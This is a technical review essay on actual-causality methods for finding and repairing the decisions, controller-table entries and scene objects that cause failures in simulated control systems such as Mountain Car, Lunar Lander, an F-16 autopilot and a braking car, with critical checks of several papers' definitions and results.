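Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour test the method on three simulated systems. One is Mountain Car, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and reward. A car starts in a valley and must reach a flag on the right-hand hill, at position 0.6, within 100 steps. Missing this deadline is the safety violation. At each step the engine changes the speed by at most 0.001, while gravity can change it by up to 0.0025, so the car often has to back up the left-hand slope first to gain momentum. The runs come from 47 networks that choose the acceleration from the car's position and speed, and 17% of them succeed.

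In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft must come down on a pad at the origin within 500 steps. At each step, its controller does nothing or fires the left, main or right engine. Researchers trained over 570 networks and ran them under four strengths of wind, three of gravity and three of turbulence. Only 11% of these runs succeeded.

The third system is an F-16 autopilot that uses model predictive control, which chooses each action by optimising over the predictions of a model of the aircraft. The system contains no neural network. Its two tasks are reaching a set altitude, which it does in 21% of runs, and recovering from a dangerous position near the ground, which it does in 33%.

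On Lunar Lander, the loop processed up to 80,000 runs in under 250 seconds, while the plain Z3 search reached its 1,200-second limit at 20,000 runs. Without the loop, ordinary data-analysis search functions did better than Z3 but still timed out at 55,000 runs. The fastest version in all three systems combined these functions with the loop, so for a large log, much of the gain comes from not using an SMT solver.

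The paper also tests different values of α on sets of 1,000 runs. With the data-analysis search on Mountain Car, a sample of 1% took 28 rounds of enlargement and 1,024 milliseconds, 5% took 7 rounds and 475 milliseconds, and 10% took 2 rounds and 102 milliseconds. The largest sample was the fastest in every reported combination, so the best value may lie above 10%, although the paper describes a trade-off because larger samples make each round slower.

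Each cause they report is a single decision. In Mountain Car, the cause of one failure is accelerating to the right at the first step. In one Lunar Lander run, the craft has drifted left to a horizontal position of −0.32, at a height of 0.15, when it fires its main engine. It lands at −0.36, off the pad. In another run, the craft is at the same position but fires its left engine, moves right, and lands at −0.02. They conclude that firing the main engine at −0.32 was the actual cause of the failure.

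The paper's F-16 example compares two climbs from 1,450 to 1,800 feet. In the failing run, the autopilot begins with 64% throttle, then applies full throttle and raises the nose to nearly 45 degrees. When it corrects, the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) falls to −17 degrees, below the limit of −15. The successful run begins with no throttle and almost the same elevator setting. The paper identifies the autopilot's first decision as the cause of the failure.

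### What the conditions let through

In the Mountain Car example, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour place position, speed and action all in Z, which leaves W empty. AC2(b) applies only to runs that differ from the failing run on W. No two runs can differ on an empty set of variables, so AC2(b) applies to no run and holds whatever the log contains. They also conclude that AC2(b) holds, but their argument is that a third run, identical to the failing one, also fails. The formula does not apply to that third run, because that run does not differ from the failing one on W.

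A non-empty W would not help much. Failure is normally defined by variables in Z, such as the car's final position, and AC2(b) covers only runs that agree with the failing run on all of Z, so those runs must fail too. The original Halpern-Pearl clause is more demanding because it lets some of the variables in Z change, which can change the outcome.

Without a working sufficiency condition, the conditions require only one run that contains both the cause and the failure and another that contains neither. Suppose the braking car's log also records whether its headlights were on. They were on when it crashed. In another run from the same starting point, the headlights were off, and a controller with a threshold of 30 m stopped the car in time. "The headlights were on" then meets all three conditions as printed. In a causal model with equations, it would not qualify as a cause, because switching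 off the headlights does not change the distance or the speed.

The method also leaves out AC3, the requirement that a cause be minimal, which the paper says is not the most important condition. The search may therefore find the right decision but include irrelevant facts, as in "the car coasted at 24.8 m with its headlights on". The conditions also don't require the cause to be the earliest decision that meets them. In the Lunar Lander result, both controllers overused the right engine near the start, which pushed the craft to the left. The search compared two runs that shared this mistake, so it could only find a later difference. A log that included a run without the drift might have led to an earlier cause.

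The data-analysis version is stricter than the formula. As Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour describe it, the analyst takes a failing run and searches for others with the same features apart from the suspected decision. This would exclude the headlights if the log contained close enough matches. *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (2023) makes closeness part of the definition. In one version, the distance between two runs is the number of positions where their states have different labels. The analyst finds the smallest number of changes that would avoid the suspected cause. It counts as a cause only if every run at that distance that avoids it also avoids the failure. One of the closest runs with the headlights off is otherwise identical to the crash and still ends in a collision, so the headlights are not a cause. An algorithm can check this condition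 in polynomial time for three common distance measures, but it needs a model of the possible runs, not just a log.

Comparing a failing and a successful run from the same starting state shows that another strategy would have reached the flag, but not that the failing network would have reached it after one different action. Mountain Car has no randomness, so a deterministic network that starts twice from the same state produces the same run twice. The two runs must therefore come from different networks, unless somebody forced an action by hand, and the paper describes no such step. The runs also differ in more than the first action. In the failing run every action shown is to the right, and in the successful one the first two are both to the left.

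The printed numbers are also doubtful. In the successful run, the speed falls from 0.02 to −0.01 in a single step. According to the paper's equations, accelerating to the left at that position can lower the speed by only 0.0035, so changing one action in the stated model did not produce the printed run.

The Lunar Lander comparison is more persuasive, because the two runs have the same position just before they diverge. But the figure does not show their velocities, and the paper's model leaves out the craft's angle. The main engine also pushes a tilted craft sideways, so the right action depends on the angle. The successful craft then moves 0.30 to the right while descending only 0.11, which presumably takes many more decisions, and a different controller makes them. The F-16 comparison has a similar weakness. The elevator settings hardly differ at the first step, but at the second they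 are −25 degrees in the failing run and −12 in the successful one. The milder second action may have saved the aircraft regardless of the initial throttle.

The decisions identified in the paper may still be real causes. A replay would show whether they are. It would return the failing lander to −0.32, fire its left engine once instead of its main engine, and let the same network continue.

### When chance affects the outcome

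In wind or with a noisy sensor, the same decision can lead to a landing on one occasion and a crash on another. A cause may therefore not guarantee failure, but it must make failure more probable. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour, 2025) adapts a definition by the philosopher Luke Fenton-Glynn to this case. It models the system as a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to the next. A condition is a probabilistic actual cause if failure through that condition is more probable than failure without it, in every counterfactual case where the variables in W keep their actual values.

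Their example is a small version of Mountain Car. From the starting state, the car moves with probability 0.5 to position 0.3, where the controller accelerates to the right, and otherwise to position 0.4, where it does not accelerate. The probability of passing through position 0.3 and then failing is

0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.345,

and the probability of failing without passing through it is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Since 0.345 is greater than 0.15, being at position 0.3 with that speed and action is a cause.

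This calculation mixes how dangerous a state is with how often the car reaches it. The two states are equally likely here, so the result is still correct. Suppose instead that the car reaches state A with probability 0.9 and fails from there 10% of the time, and reaches state B with probability 0.1 and fails from there 30% of the time. Failure through A has probability 0.09 and failure without it 0.03, so A counts as a cause, although the car is only a third as likely to fail from A as from B. Comparing the chance of failure once the car is in each state (0.69 against 0.3 in the paper's example) would avoid this error.

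The formula and its encoding also differ from the worked example. They compute only the probability of reaching the suspected state when failure is still possible from there. In the example that probability is 0.5, not 0.345. With the formula as printed, a state could count as a cause even if failure from it were extremely unlikely, so anyone who implements the definition should check which quantity the program computes.

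To speed up the search, Rafieioskouei and colleagues merge states that match on a list of yes/no conditions, such as the position being at least 0.4. A merged state has a range of possible failure probabilities, so the algorithm accepts a cause only if the lowest probability of failure with it exceeds the highest probability without it. If no candidate passes, the algorithm splits a merged state and tries again. In the example, the first attempt finds no cause because one merged state has a failure probability anywhere between 0.2 and 0.9. After splitting that state, the algorithm identifies position 0.3 as the cause.

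The reported savings in running time reach 95%, and results on large models support this figure. On an F-16 model with 13,842 states, the plain search took 9,582 seconds and the faster of two versions of the loop took 396. Small models can take longer with merging. On a Lunar Lander model with 192 states, the time rose from 0.09 to about 0.20 seconds. The rule for choosing which state to split also affects running time. On a Lunar Lander model with 5,670 states, one rule took 18.6 seconds and the other 4.0, compared with 6.6 for the plain search.

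These experiments improve on the earlier ones because each of the two neural test systems uses a single trained controller under different starting conditions and noise, so a counterfactual no longer has to come from another network. The noise is artificial, since the original simulations are deterministic and the probabilities are random numbers scaled to add up to one. The results are evidence about the speed of the search, but the probabilities are not estimates for real wind or turbulence.

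The causes they find are also whole states, not decisions. In one F-16 simulation, the cause is being at 1,293 feet with a particular speed, pitch, angle of attack and G-force, from which failure is certain. A similar state at 1,241 feet leads to failure with probability 0.19. In Lunar Lander, the cause is a position to the right of the pad, with a certain velocity and the main engine firing. An engineer learns at which state failure became certain, but not whether the controller could have avoided reaching it. The paper attributes the F-16 failure to noise that drove the aircraft into a bad state.

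### Asking a language model for a better action

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, change the decisions of a single network and test the result with model checking, in which a program examines every state that a system can reach and computes the exact probability of a violation. They test a simulated robot that cleans rooms with a limited battery. Its controller is a network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons, trained by reinforcement learning.

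The method first builds the part of the state space that the robot can reach under its controller, and the model checker Storm computes the probability of a violation. The method then extracts every state in which the controller's action leads directly to a violation. For each one, a language model (GPT-4 Turbo, since superseded) receives a description of the environment, the state and the action, and returns an explanation of what went wrong and another action. Finally, the method substitutes the new actions, leaves the rest of the controller unchanged, and runs Storm again.

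| Violation | Original controller | Language model, plain description | Language model, formal description | Controller's second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs out of energy | 0.603 | 0.406 | 0.422 | 0.660 |
| Charges wrongly | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Changes rooms wrongly | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Idles wrongly | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.050 | 0.000 |

The last column is the baseline, which takes the action that the network ranked second. With a general description, the language model did better than the baseline only at avoiding running out of energy. In the other three cases the results were equal, so its only possible advantage there was the explanation. The authors judged about three quarters of the first 44 explanations for running out of energy to be correct, but acknowledge that such judgements may be subjective. The wording of the description also mattered a great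 deal. A description written for the energy problem reduced the probability of running out of energy to 0.265, compared with 0.406 for the general one.

The second run of Storm is the most convincing part of this method. It tests the proposed actions against every reachable state, whereas the Mountain Car and Lunar Lander comparisons use only the runs in the log. Since Storm does the testing, the search may not need a language model. The robot has only nine actions, so an analyst could try all eight alternatives in each dangerous state, or have a model checker compute the lowest probability of violation that any choice of actions could achieve. Gross and Spieker don't report comparing the language model with either approach.

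They acknowledge that the method can repair a failure only if changing one action, in the state just before the violation, would prevent it. That excludes most failures of heavy or fast machines. At its last decision before the collision, the braking car is 0.18 m from the barrier, moving at 3.2 m/s and already braking. The only alternative is to coast, which would make the crash worse. To find a decision worth changing, the analyst would have to go back past 28 decisions made in states from which no sequence of actions avoids the barrier, to the decision to coast at 24.8 m.

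## Finding the faulty part of the controller's input-output behaviour

Replacing the decision to coast at 24.8 m saves the car in one run. To stop the failure from recurring, an engineer has to change the controller's rule. But a neural network seldom has a single threshold to adjust, and its maker may keep the weights secret.

*Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by treating the controller as a table that lists an output for every input. An engineer who can run the network on any input can fill in the table without looking inside the network. The method then searches for the entries that caused the failure and what they should have been.

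An engineer who has the weights can also intervene inside the network. *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025) perturbs the weights of one layer at a time and measures how far the machine then strays from its intended path, to choose which layer to adapt after a fault. This identifies an influential layer but doesn't show what the controller did wrong. A table entry such as "coasts at 24 to 32 m" is easier to interpret.

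### From a network to a finite table

The simplest model of this kind has one variable for each possible input, and the variable's value is the controller's output for that input. This model can express any change to the controller's behaviour. But distance is continuous, so even a model of the braking car would need infinitely many variables, and no search could check them all.

Lu and colleagues therefore divide the inputs and outputs into cells and treat all inputs in a cell alike:

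1. Cut the range of outputs into cells of equal width.
2. Cut the range of inputs into cells, and halve their width until the controller's outputs for each input cell all lie in one output cell.
3. Rebuild a controller from the table. For any input, it returns the centre of the matching output cell.
4. Simulate the rebuilt controller from the original starting state. If its verdict on the safety property differs from the original's, halve the output cells and go back to step 2.

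The braking car's controller has only two outputs, brake and coast, so only its input needs to be divided into cells. Suppose the first cell covers all readings from 0 to 64 m. The controller brakes in part of this cell and coasts in the rest, so the analyst halves it. With cells of 32 m and then 16 m, one cell still contains both actions. With cells of 8 m, a border falls on the 24 m threshold, and the table has eight entries, with braking in the three cells up to 24 m and coasting in the five beyond. The controller rebuilt from this table makes the same decisions as the original, and the car hits the barrier, so the procedure stops.

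The halving would not have stopped if the threshold had been 23.9 m. Repeatedly halving 64 m never puts a border there, so one cell would always contain both actions. A continuous controller has the same problem wherever its output crosses from one output cell to the next inside an input cell. The paper's proof that the halving must end does not account for this case. A simple remedy is to give each input cell the output that the controller produces at the cell's centre. The error then shrinks with the cells, and the rest of the proof works.

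The proof also depends on three assumptions. The simulator must be exact and deterministic, so the controller and the starting state fix the whole run. The controller must be Lipschitz-continuous, meaning its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. And the verdict must be the same for every controller whose outputs are all within some small distance ε of the original's. Under these assumptions, a fine enough table will reproduce the original verdict.

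Many networks with continuous outputs are Lipschitz-continuous, but a controller that switches between separate actions, like the braking car's or Lunar Lander's, is not. Lu and colleagues expect the assumption about ε to hold almost always, because it fails only if the original controller lies exactly on the border between success and failure. Their expectation is reasonable, but a controller close to the border may need very small cells. Halving the cell width doubles the number of cells if the controller has one input and multiplies it by 256 if it has eight.

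Few engineers have an exact simulator, and *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* addresses repair when the system's dynamics are unknown. For stochastic systems, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) looks for the fewest changes to a recorded run's actions that keep the expected reward above a threshold, even under the least favourable probabilities the model allows. The resulting changes apply to particular moments and states in that run, so they repair the run rather than the controller's general rule.

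### Ordering the alternatives by closeness

A cause has to be minimal, so the search needs a way to tell which of two repairs changes less. Counting the table entries that each repair changes is too crude. Suppose the car could brake at 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 m/s², and the controller chose 0 (coasting) in a certain cell where either 1 or 4 would have prevented the crash. Each repair changes one entry, so the count doesn't show that braking at 1 is closer to coasting.

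Lu and colleagues solve this by replacing each entry with a series of yes/no variables. The variables for one input cell of the car would be "brakes at 1 or more", "brakes at 2 or more", and so on up to 4. Changing the output from 0 to 1 switches only the first variable, while changing it from 0 to 4 switches all four. One repair is closer to the original than another if it switches a proper subset of the variables that the other switches.

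This is only a partial order. A repair that brakes gently at 30 m and one that brakes gently at 50 m switch different variables, so neither is closer. The search can therefore end at a repair it can't reduce further, even though a quite different repair would change fewer entries. *A Query-Optimal Algorithm for Finding Counterfactuals* (2022) draws the same distinction for classifiers, where the smallest change that works is always minimal but other minimal changes may be larger.

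### Finding a repair and reducing it to a cause

The search draws complete tables at random and simulates each one until the property holds. It then restores the original entries in the successful table step by step, running the simulator each time. It keeps a restored value if the property still holds and otherwise puts the changed value back. The remaining changes are the repair, and the original values in those places are the reported cause.

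Suppose the search for the braking car draws a table that brakes in every cell. It restores "coast" at 24 to 32 m, and the car still stops in time. The same happens at 32 to 40 m, 40 to 48 m and 48 to 56 m. Only restoring the last entry, 56 to 64 m, brings back the collision. The search reports coasting at 56 to 64 m as the cause, and the repair is to brake there. With this repair, the car brakes for three steps at the start of the run, slows to 12.8 m/s, and later stops in time under its old rule.

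If the search had worked through the cells in the opposite order, it would have reported coasting at 24 to 32 m. Changing any one of the five coasting entries prevents this collision, so each is an actual cause by itself. Most engineers would choose the entry at 24 to 32 m, because that is where the controller should have started to brake, but the method gives no reason to prefer it.

Lu and colleagues prove that the reported set is an actual cause. Their proof holds no other variables fixed, so it amounts to a but-for test on table entries. However, the definition they state follows the 2001 version, under which every cause is a single fact. When the search reports several entries, and changing all of them prevents the failure but changing only some does not, the result fits Halpern's 2015 definition, under which each entry is part of a cause.

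If the search succeeds, the property is certain to hold after the repair, because the search returns only tables that have already passed in the simulator. This guarantee covers only the starting state of the failing run.

The guarantee for an unsuccessful search is statistical. Let p be the largest share of successful tables that the analyst is willing to overlook. After

N = (1/p − 1) z²

failures in a row, she can say with the chosen confidence that at most a share p of all tables would have worked, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For p = 0.001, N is 3,838.

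The abstract makes a stronger claim, that such a search gives high confidence that the controller did not cause the violation. This doesn't follow, because 0.1% of the possible tables can still be a very large number. Suppose a run succeeds only if the output is in the upper half of its range in 15 particular cells. One random table in 32,768 meets this condition, so a search of 3,838 tables would find none of them about nine times in ten. The analyst would then conclude that the controller was not the cause, even though changing 15 entries could have repaired it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a small fraction of such a large space can still contain many solutions, and suggest a better-informed search.

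### The Mountain Car experiment

Lu and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car, using a small network that had failed to bring the car from rest to position 0.45 within 110 steps. The halving stopped at 18 intervals of position, 14 of velocity and 20 of engine output. This gives 252 input cells, 5,040 yes/no variables and about 10³²⁸ possible tables.

Random sampling found three tables that reached the target in time, and all three still did after the search moved them closer to the original. For the first, the reported cause was the controller's output in 153 of the 252 cells. Restoring the entries one step at a time took 1,231 simulations and about two and a half hours, while a binary-search version took 880 simulations and 83 minutes.

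The set of 153 cells can't be minimal. The car makes at most 110 decisions before the deadline, so the repaired run uses at most 110 entries. Restoring an entry that this run never uses would leave the run unchanged, so at least 43 of the 153 changes are unnecessary. The proof of minimality assumes that the random search would have returned a smaller set of changes if one had worked, but a random search may never draw that table. One likely reason for the excess is that the algorithm, as printed, goes through the table only once. The car may need an entry when the algorithm tests it, but no longer use it after later changes alter the car's path. Repeating the pass until nothing more changes would remove such entries from the set.

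Even a minimal set could include entries that the failing run never used. Changing one entry may send the car into new states where the original controller would also have failed, so the repair has to change the entries for those states too. They count as part of the cause because the controller would have given the wrong output in those states.

The repaired controllers in this experiment are the tables themselves. An engineer might prefer to keep the network and override it only in the changed cells. In the other cells, the network's outputs can differ from the table's by up to 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1. These differences can add up over a hundred steps, so she would have to simulate the combined controller before relying on it.

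### When a repair works but the diagnosis is wrong

Five different repairs to the braking car's table work, which is a reason to doubt that a successful repair identifies the fault. The fault may also lie outside the controller. The car with worn brakes needs 32.7 m to stop from 14 m/s and begins braking at 30 m. Changing the table to start braking at 40 m would prevent the crash, so the search would report a cause in the controller, even though the brakes would still be worn.

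To measure how often repair succeeds without diagnosis, or diagnosis without repair, a researcher needs networks whose fault is known. In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, Crayton (2026) planted faults in small networks that play repeated games by changing what each network did in one situation. He then asked a language model to repair the network and to name the first round in which it went wrong. Of 18 replies, 4 repaired the network and 5 located the fault, but only 2 did both.

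Undoing the planted fault required changing two weights. In response to the original request, all four successful repairs changed only one weight and produced a different, equally good strategy. After Crayton reworded the request, two replies succeeded, and one of them made the two-weight correction. The sample is small and the networks don't control machines, but the result shows that a repair can restore the best possible performance without undoing the fault.

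Crayton's experiment is also evidence against treating the smallest successful change as the root cause, because the repairs that worked were smaller than the fault. *CausalFlow* (2026), which repairs failed runs of language-model agents, makes this assumption when it ranks successful replacements for a step by how few words they change.

### Runs that a repair can break

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their repaired controller may violate the property from other starting states. For example, a car that starts 50 m from the barrier at 14 m/s never uses the repaired entry, which brakes at 56 to 64 m, so it still hits the barrier at 3 m/s. Braking at 24 to 32 m would prevent both this crash and the original one.

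The better repair has side effects too. Suppose the car must also stop within 15 m of the barrier. A car that starts at 59.8 m and 10 m/s stops 11.3 m from the barrier under the original rule but 19.3 m from it after the repair, so a successful run now fails.

The same five researchers took up this problem in a later paper, *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland et al., 2023). They divide the possible starting states into regions and use a program called Verisig to try to prove that every run from a region succeeds. They protect the regions for which they find a proof and try to repair those in which sampling finds a failure.

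The repair makes small random changes to all of the network's weights. It accepts changes that improve the runs from a failing region, and occasionally ones that make them slightly worse, to avoid getting stuck. It rejects any change that makes a sampled run from a protected region fail. At the end, Verisig checks the regions again. The method no longer looks for a cause and doesn't show which behaviour was at fault.

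The researchers compared repair with and without protection on Mountain Car and on a simulated underwater vehicle that must keep its distance from a pipe:

| System and method | Failing regions repaired | Proven regions that lost their proof |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, unprotected | 730 of 896 | 9 of 141 |
| Underwater vehicle, protected | 730 of 896 | 0 of 141 |
| Mountain Car, unprotected | 189 of 523 | 29 of 366 |
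| Mountain Car, protected | 123 of 523 | 0 of 366 |

Protection reduced the number of repaired regions by about a third on Mountain Car but did not reduce it on the underwater vehicle. A region counts as repaired if 100 sampled runs all succeed, which is weaker than a proof.

The protection also has a gap. On Mountain Car, 523 regions failed before the protected repair and 123 of these stopped failing, which should have left 400, but 410 failed afterwards. The ten new failures must be among the 11 regions where sampling had found no failure but Verisig had found no proof, because the method doesn't protect such regions.

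In the 2025 journal version, *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*, Lu and colleagues compare their method with five others and find that only theirs keeps every proven region while repairing further ones. Their claim that no earlier research on repairing neural controllers had addressed preservation is too strong. Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry had already given a method that repairs one known failing state without making a separate set of states unsafe, though it works only for networks with a particular architecture.

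### Repairing the table for every starting state

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, return to changing individual cells, but with a guarantee for a whole region of starting states. They point out that the 2023 causal method's guarantee covers only the single violation being analysed. Their training produces a logic circuit that gives one action throughout each cell, so the controller is already a table and the analyst doesn't have to approximate a network by one first.

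ReachECO starts from the whole region and computes, step by step, a set guaranteed to include every state the system could reach. If this set touches an unsafe state, the method looks for a different action at that step. If no action helps, it goes back one step at a time, looking for an action that leaves a safe way to continue. A solver then picks one action for each cell so that all the repairs found so far are compatible, favouring actions close to the original ones.

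ReachECO works backwards, so it intervenes as late as possible. On the braking car, it would go back from the collision to 24.8 m, the last point at which braking still helps, and change the entry for 24 to 32 m. The forward search of the 2023 method could equally have changed the entry for 56 to 64 m. Kresse and colleagues report a similar pattern in a cruise-control task, where a car must not hit a slower one ahead. ReachECO repaired all five controllers they trained, and the changed cells lay mostly near the border beyond which even full braking can't prevent a collision.

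A successful repair comes with a proof that no run starting in the region violates the property within a fixed number of steps or, in the cruise-control task, at any time. The controller stays the same outside the changed cells. Other requirements, such as stopping near the ticket machine, need a separate check. The method also needs reliable bounds on the system's motion, and Kresse and colleagues have tried it only on systems with few state variables.

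The proof covers more than the recorded failure, but it makes the changed cells less useful as an explanation. In one experiment, a simulated car had to steer past two obstacles. The original controller was safe in all 1,000 sampled runs but failed verification. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the new controller passed. Kresse and colleagues say that some of these cells may correspond to rare failures that the sampling missed, or may have been changed only because the computation includes states that the car can never reach. If those unreachable states are the only reason verification failed, the original controller was already safe and the 39 cells did not cause any failure.

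## Finding the objects in the scene that caused the failure

An engineer who can't change the controller's rule can use the mask model to ask which obstacles caused the crash. A dozen obstacles give 4,096 mask combinations, so she also needs a way to choose which to simulate.

### What is enough for a crash, and what the crash needs

Let u₀ be the setting of the masks that gives the empty track, and u₁ the one that gives the recorded crash. As before, O is 1 if a run ends in the same type of failure as the original. A set S of obstacles is a sufficient explanation in the model M if it meets two conditions:

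- **EX1.** (M, u₀) ⊨ [S ← 1](O = 1). Putting only S on the empty track reproduces the crash.
- **EX2.** No smaller part of S meets EX1.

A necessary explanation N is instead a set of objects whose removal from the full scene prevents the crash, that is, (M, u₁) ⊨ [N ← 0](O = 0). Removing only part of N does not prevent it.

Each definition either counts an obstacle as a cause or does not, whereas responsibility gives it a score between 0 and 1. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the score as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the fact being scored. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before one voter could change the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 5–4 win, changing any winning vote would change the result, so each winning vote has responsibility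 1.

In the mask model, the other changes are removals of other obstacles. An obstacle's responsibility is therefore 1/|N|, where N is the smallest necessary explanation that contains it, or 0 if there is none. (As Elimelech and colleagues word the definition, changing any one member of N must change the outcome, which would allow only sets with one member. Their algorithm removes all of N together.)

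Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash into obstacle 6, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. If these two sets are the only sufficient explanations and adding obstacles never prevents this crash, the engineer can prevent it by removing obstacle 5, obstacle 6, or both 1 and 3. Obstacles 5 and 6 then have responsibility 1, obstacles 1 and 3 have 1/2, and all others have 0.

### Searching every subset, or the likeliest obstacles first

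Elimelech and colleagues give two algorithms for finding a sufficient explanation. The exhaustive one simulates all 2ⁿ subsets of the n obstacles that the car observed and returns the smallest subset that reproduces the crash. A method that is fast in every case probably doesn't exist. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) reports that the corresponding problem for image classifiers is co-NP-complete, which means that no efficient general algorithm for it is known.

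The other algorithm estimates each obstacle's responsibility and tries the highest scores first. It adapts a method that Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, developed for ranking pixels:

1. Draw m random sets of observed obstacles. Remove each set in turn from the original scene and run the simulator.
2. Keep the sets whose removal changed the outcome, and discard any that contains a smaller one. Give each obstacle the score 1/|N|, where N is the smallest remaining set that contains it.
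3. Starting from an empty track, put the obstacles back one at a time, highest score first, until the car crashes in the same way.
4. Optionally, simulate every subset of the obstacles now on the track, and keep the smallest that reproduces the crash.

Step 3 always succeeds, because at worst it restores the whole scene. Poor scores slow the search but can't invalidate its answer. Step 4 finds the smallest explanation among the obstacles that step 3 put back, although a smaller one may exist elsewhere in the scene.

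### Why a measure of need guides a search for what is enough

The scores measure how necessary each obstacle was for the crash, whereas the search looks for obstacles that are enough to produce it. Yaacov and colleagues say the reason for this difference is mostly practical. They estimate the scores from random changes to the scene. Most of the changed runs avoid the crash, and each of these supplies a candidate for a necessary explanation. The algorithm doesn't use the few runs that still crash, although they are also useful when the changes are removals, because the obstacles left on the track are then enough to reproduce the crash.

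The braking car shows that a high responsibility score can be misleading. Suppose that when the car is 44.4 m from the barrier, its sensor would detect a road sign if the sign were visible, and the car would brake for a tenth of a second, which is enough to prevent the collision. In the recorded run, a parked van hides the sign, and the car crashes. Removing either the van or the barrier would have prevented the crash, so both have responsibility 1. The van's score is misleading because the sufficient explanation is still the barrier alone.

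If the search tries the van first, it ends step 3 with both objects on the road. Step 4 then removes the van, but this takes extra simulations. Without step 4, the explanation given to the engineer would include an unnecessary object.

This mismatch arises because adding an object, the sign, can prevent the crash. Kelly and Chockler call a classifier monotonic if, roughly, revealing more of the original input never changes its output. They prove that every sufficient explanation of a monotonic classifier shares a member with every necessary one. The two explanations here, the barrier and the van, have no member in common, so the car with its scene isn't monotonic. Image classifiers aren't monotonic either. In one of their examples, a network classifies a small part of a photograph as a ladybug, classifies it as a newt when a few more pixels are revealed, and classifies the full picture as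 a ladybug again.

Kelly and Chockler also consider a stricter kind of sufficiency, under which the chosen elements must produce the same result no matter which other elements are present. For the braking car, this explanation is the barrier and the van, because with both present the car crashes whether or not there is a sign. These explanations share a member with every necessary explanation even without monotonicity, so responsibility should be a better guide to them. They are also harder to check, because for a set of 3 obstacles out of 11, the engineer would have to simulate all 256 combinations of the other 8. Elimelech and colleagues mention that an explanation could cover several settings but consider only the empty track.

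### The test on 32 crashes

Elimelech and colleagues tested both algorithms on the neural-controlled car from their track example, using the simple simulator LiteRacer. They produced 32 crashes with the method of *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024), which treats the search for a failing scene as a path-planning problem. All the crashes were on the same track, eight each with 6, 9, 12 and 15 obstacles. The table gives the median number of simulations, including those the guided search used to estimate responsibility.

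| Obstacles | Exhaustive | Guided, 100 samples | Guided, 200 samples | Guided, 300 samples | Size of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 137 | 237 | 337 | 2 |
| 9 | 192 | 177 | 342 | 442 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 621 | 335 | 435 | 3 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 1,261 | 399 | 435 | 3 |

The figures for the guided search include step 4. With this step, the guided search found explanations as small as those from the exhaustive search in every case. When step 4 was skipped, the search took only 105 to 109 simulations with 100 samples, but the median explanation had 5 to 9.5 obstacles.

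Elimelech and colleagues conclude that guided search with step 4 takes less effort than exhaustive search. This is true for 12 obstacles, and for 15 obstacles with at least 200 samples. With 6 obstacles, exhaustive search takes less effort at every sample size, since it needs only 64 simulations and guided search uses at least 100 to estimate scores. Guided search also takes more effort with 15 obstacles and 100 samples. The effort of step 4 doubles with each obstacle that step 3 has put back, and with only 100 samples the ranking was so poor that step 3 put back a median of 9.5 obstacles.

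The reduction from 1,152 to 399 simulations is also less precise than it looks. Exhaustive search always takes a power of two, and the median of eight crashes is the average of the middle two. The only two powers of two that average 1,152 are 256 and 2,048, so the car had observed 8 obstacles in one of those crashes and 11 in the other. Every other crash took either at most 256 simulations or at least 2,048.

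A more serious problem is that the exhaustive search continues after it has found the smallest explanation. An engineer could instead try subsets from smallest to largest and stop at the first success, which also guarantees the smallest answer. To find a three-obstacle explanation, she would need at most 1 + 11 + 55 + 165 = 232 simulations with 11 obstacles, and at most 93 with 8. Both are well below 399, so on crashes like these the simpler search would have needed fewer simulations than the guided one.

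The ranking contributed little in the smallest scenes. With 6 obstacles, the median explanation had 2, but the guided search put back a median of 5 before the crash recurred. Putting the obstacles back in random order would also have taken a median of 5 for an explanation of two. With 12 obstacles, of which the car typically observed 10, random order would have taken 9 for an explanation of three. The guided search took 9 with 100 samples and 7 with 200, so the ranking helped only with the larger sample.

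Yaacov and colleagues' work on necessary explanations provides better evidence for responsibility, since the score and the goal both concern which obstacles were necessary for the crash. The exhaustive search does try small subsets first here, and it stops at the first success. The obstacle that the car hit stays in place, so the search can't return the trivial answer of removing it. With 15 to 19 obstacles, guided search needed fewer simulations in all 75 combinations of track and obstacle number. The reduction was as large as 447 to 97 in LiteRacer, but as small as 340 to 324 in MetaDrive, a more detailed driving simulator.

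### An older way to shrink a failing test

Delta debugging, a method from software engineering, takes less computation for this kind of problem. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* describes how it cuts a failing scenario into pieces, tests each piece alone, and then tests the scenario with each piece removed in turn. If any of these smaller scenarios still fails, the algorithm repeats the process on it. Otherwise, it cuts the scenario into smaller pieces, until it is removing one element at a time.

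Trying to remove each obstacle once takes 11 simulations in a scene with 11 obstacles. If adding obstacles never prevents the crash, this finds a minimal explanation, though not always the smallest one. Otherwise, the result may still contain two obstacles that the engineer could remove together but not separately. Neither of the 2026 papers on sufficient explanations compares its search with delta debugging, which seems the most important comparison missing from their experiments.

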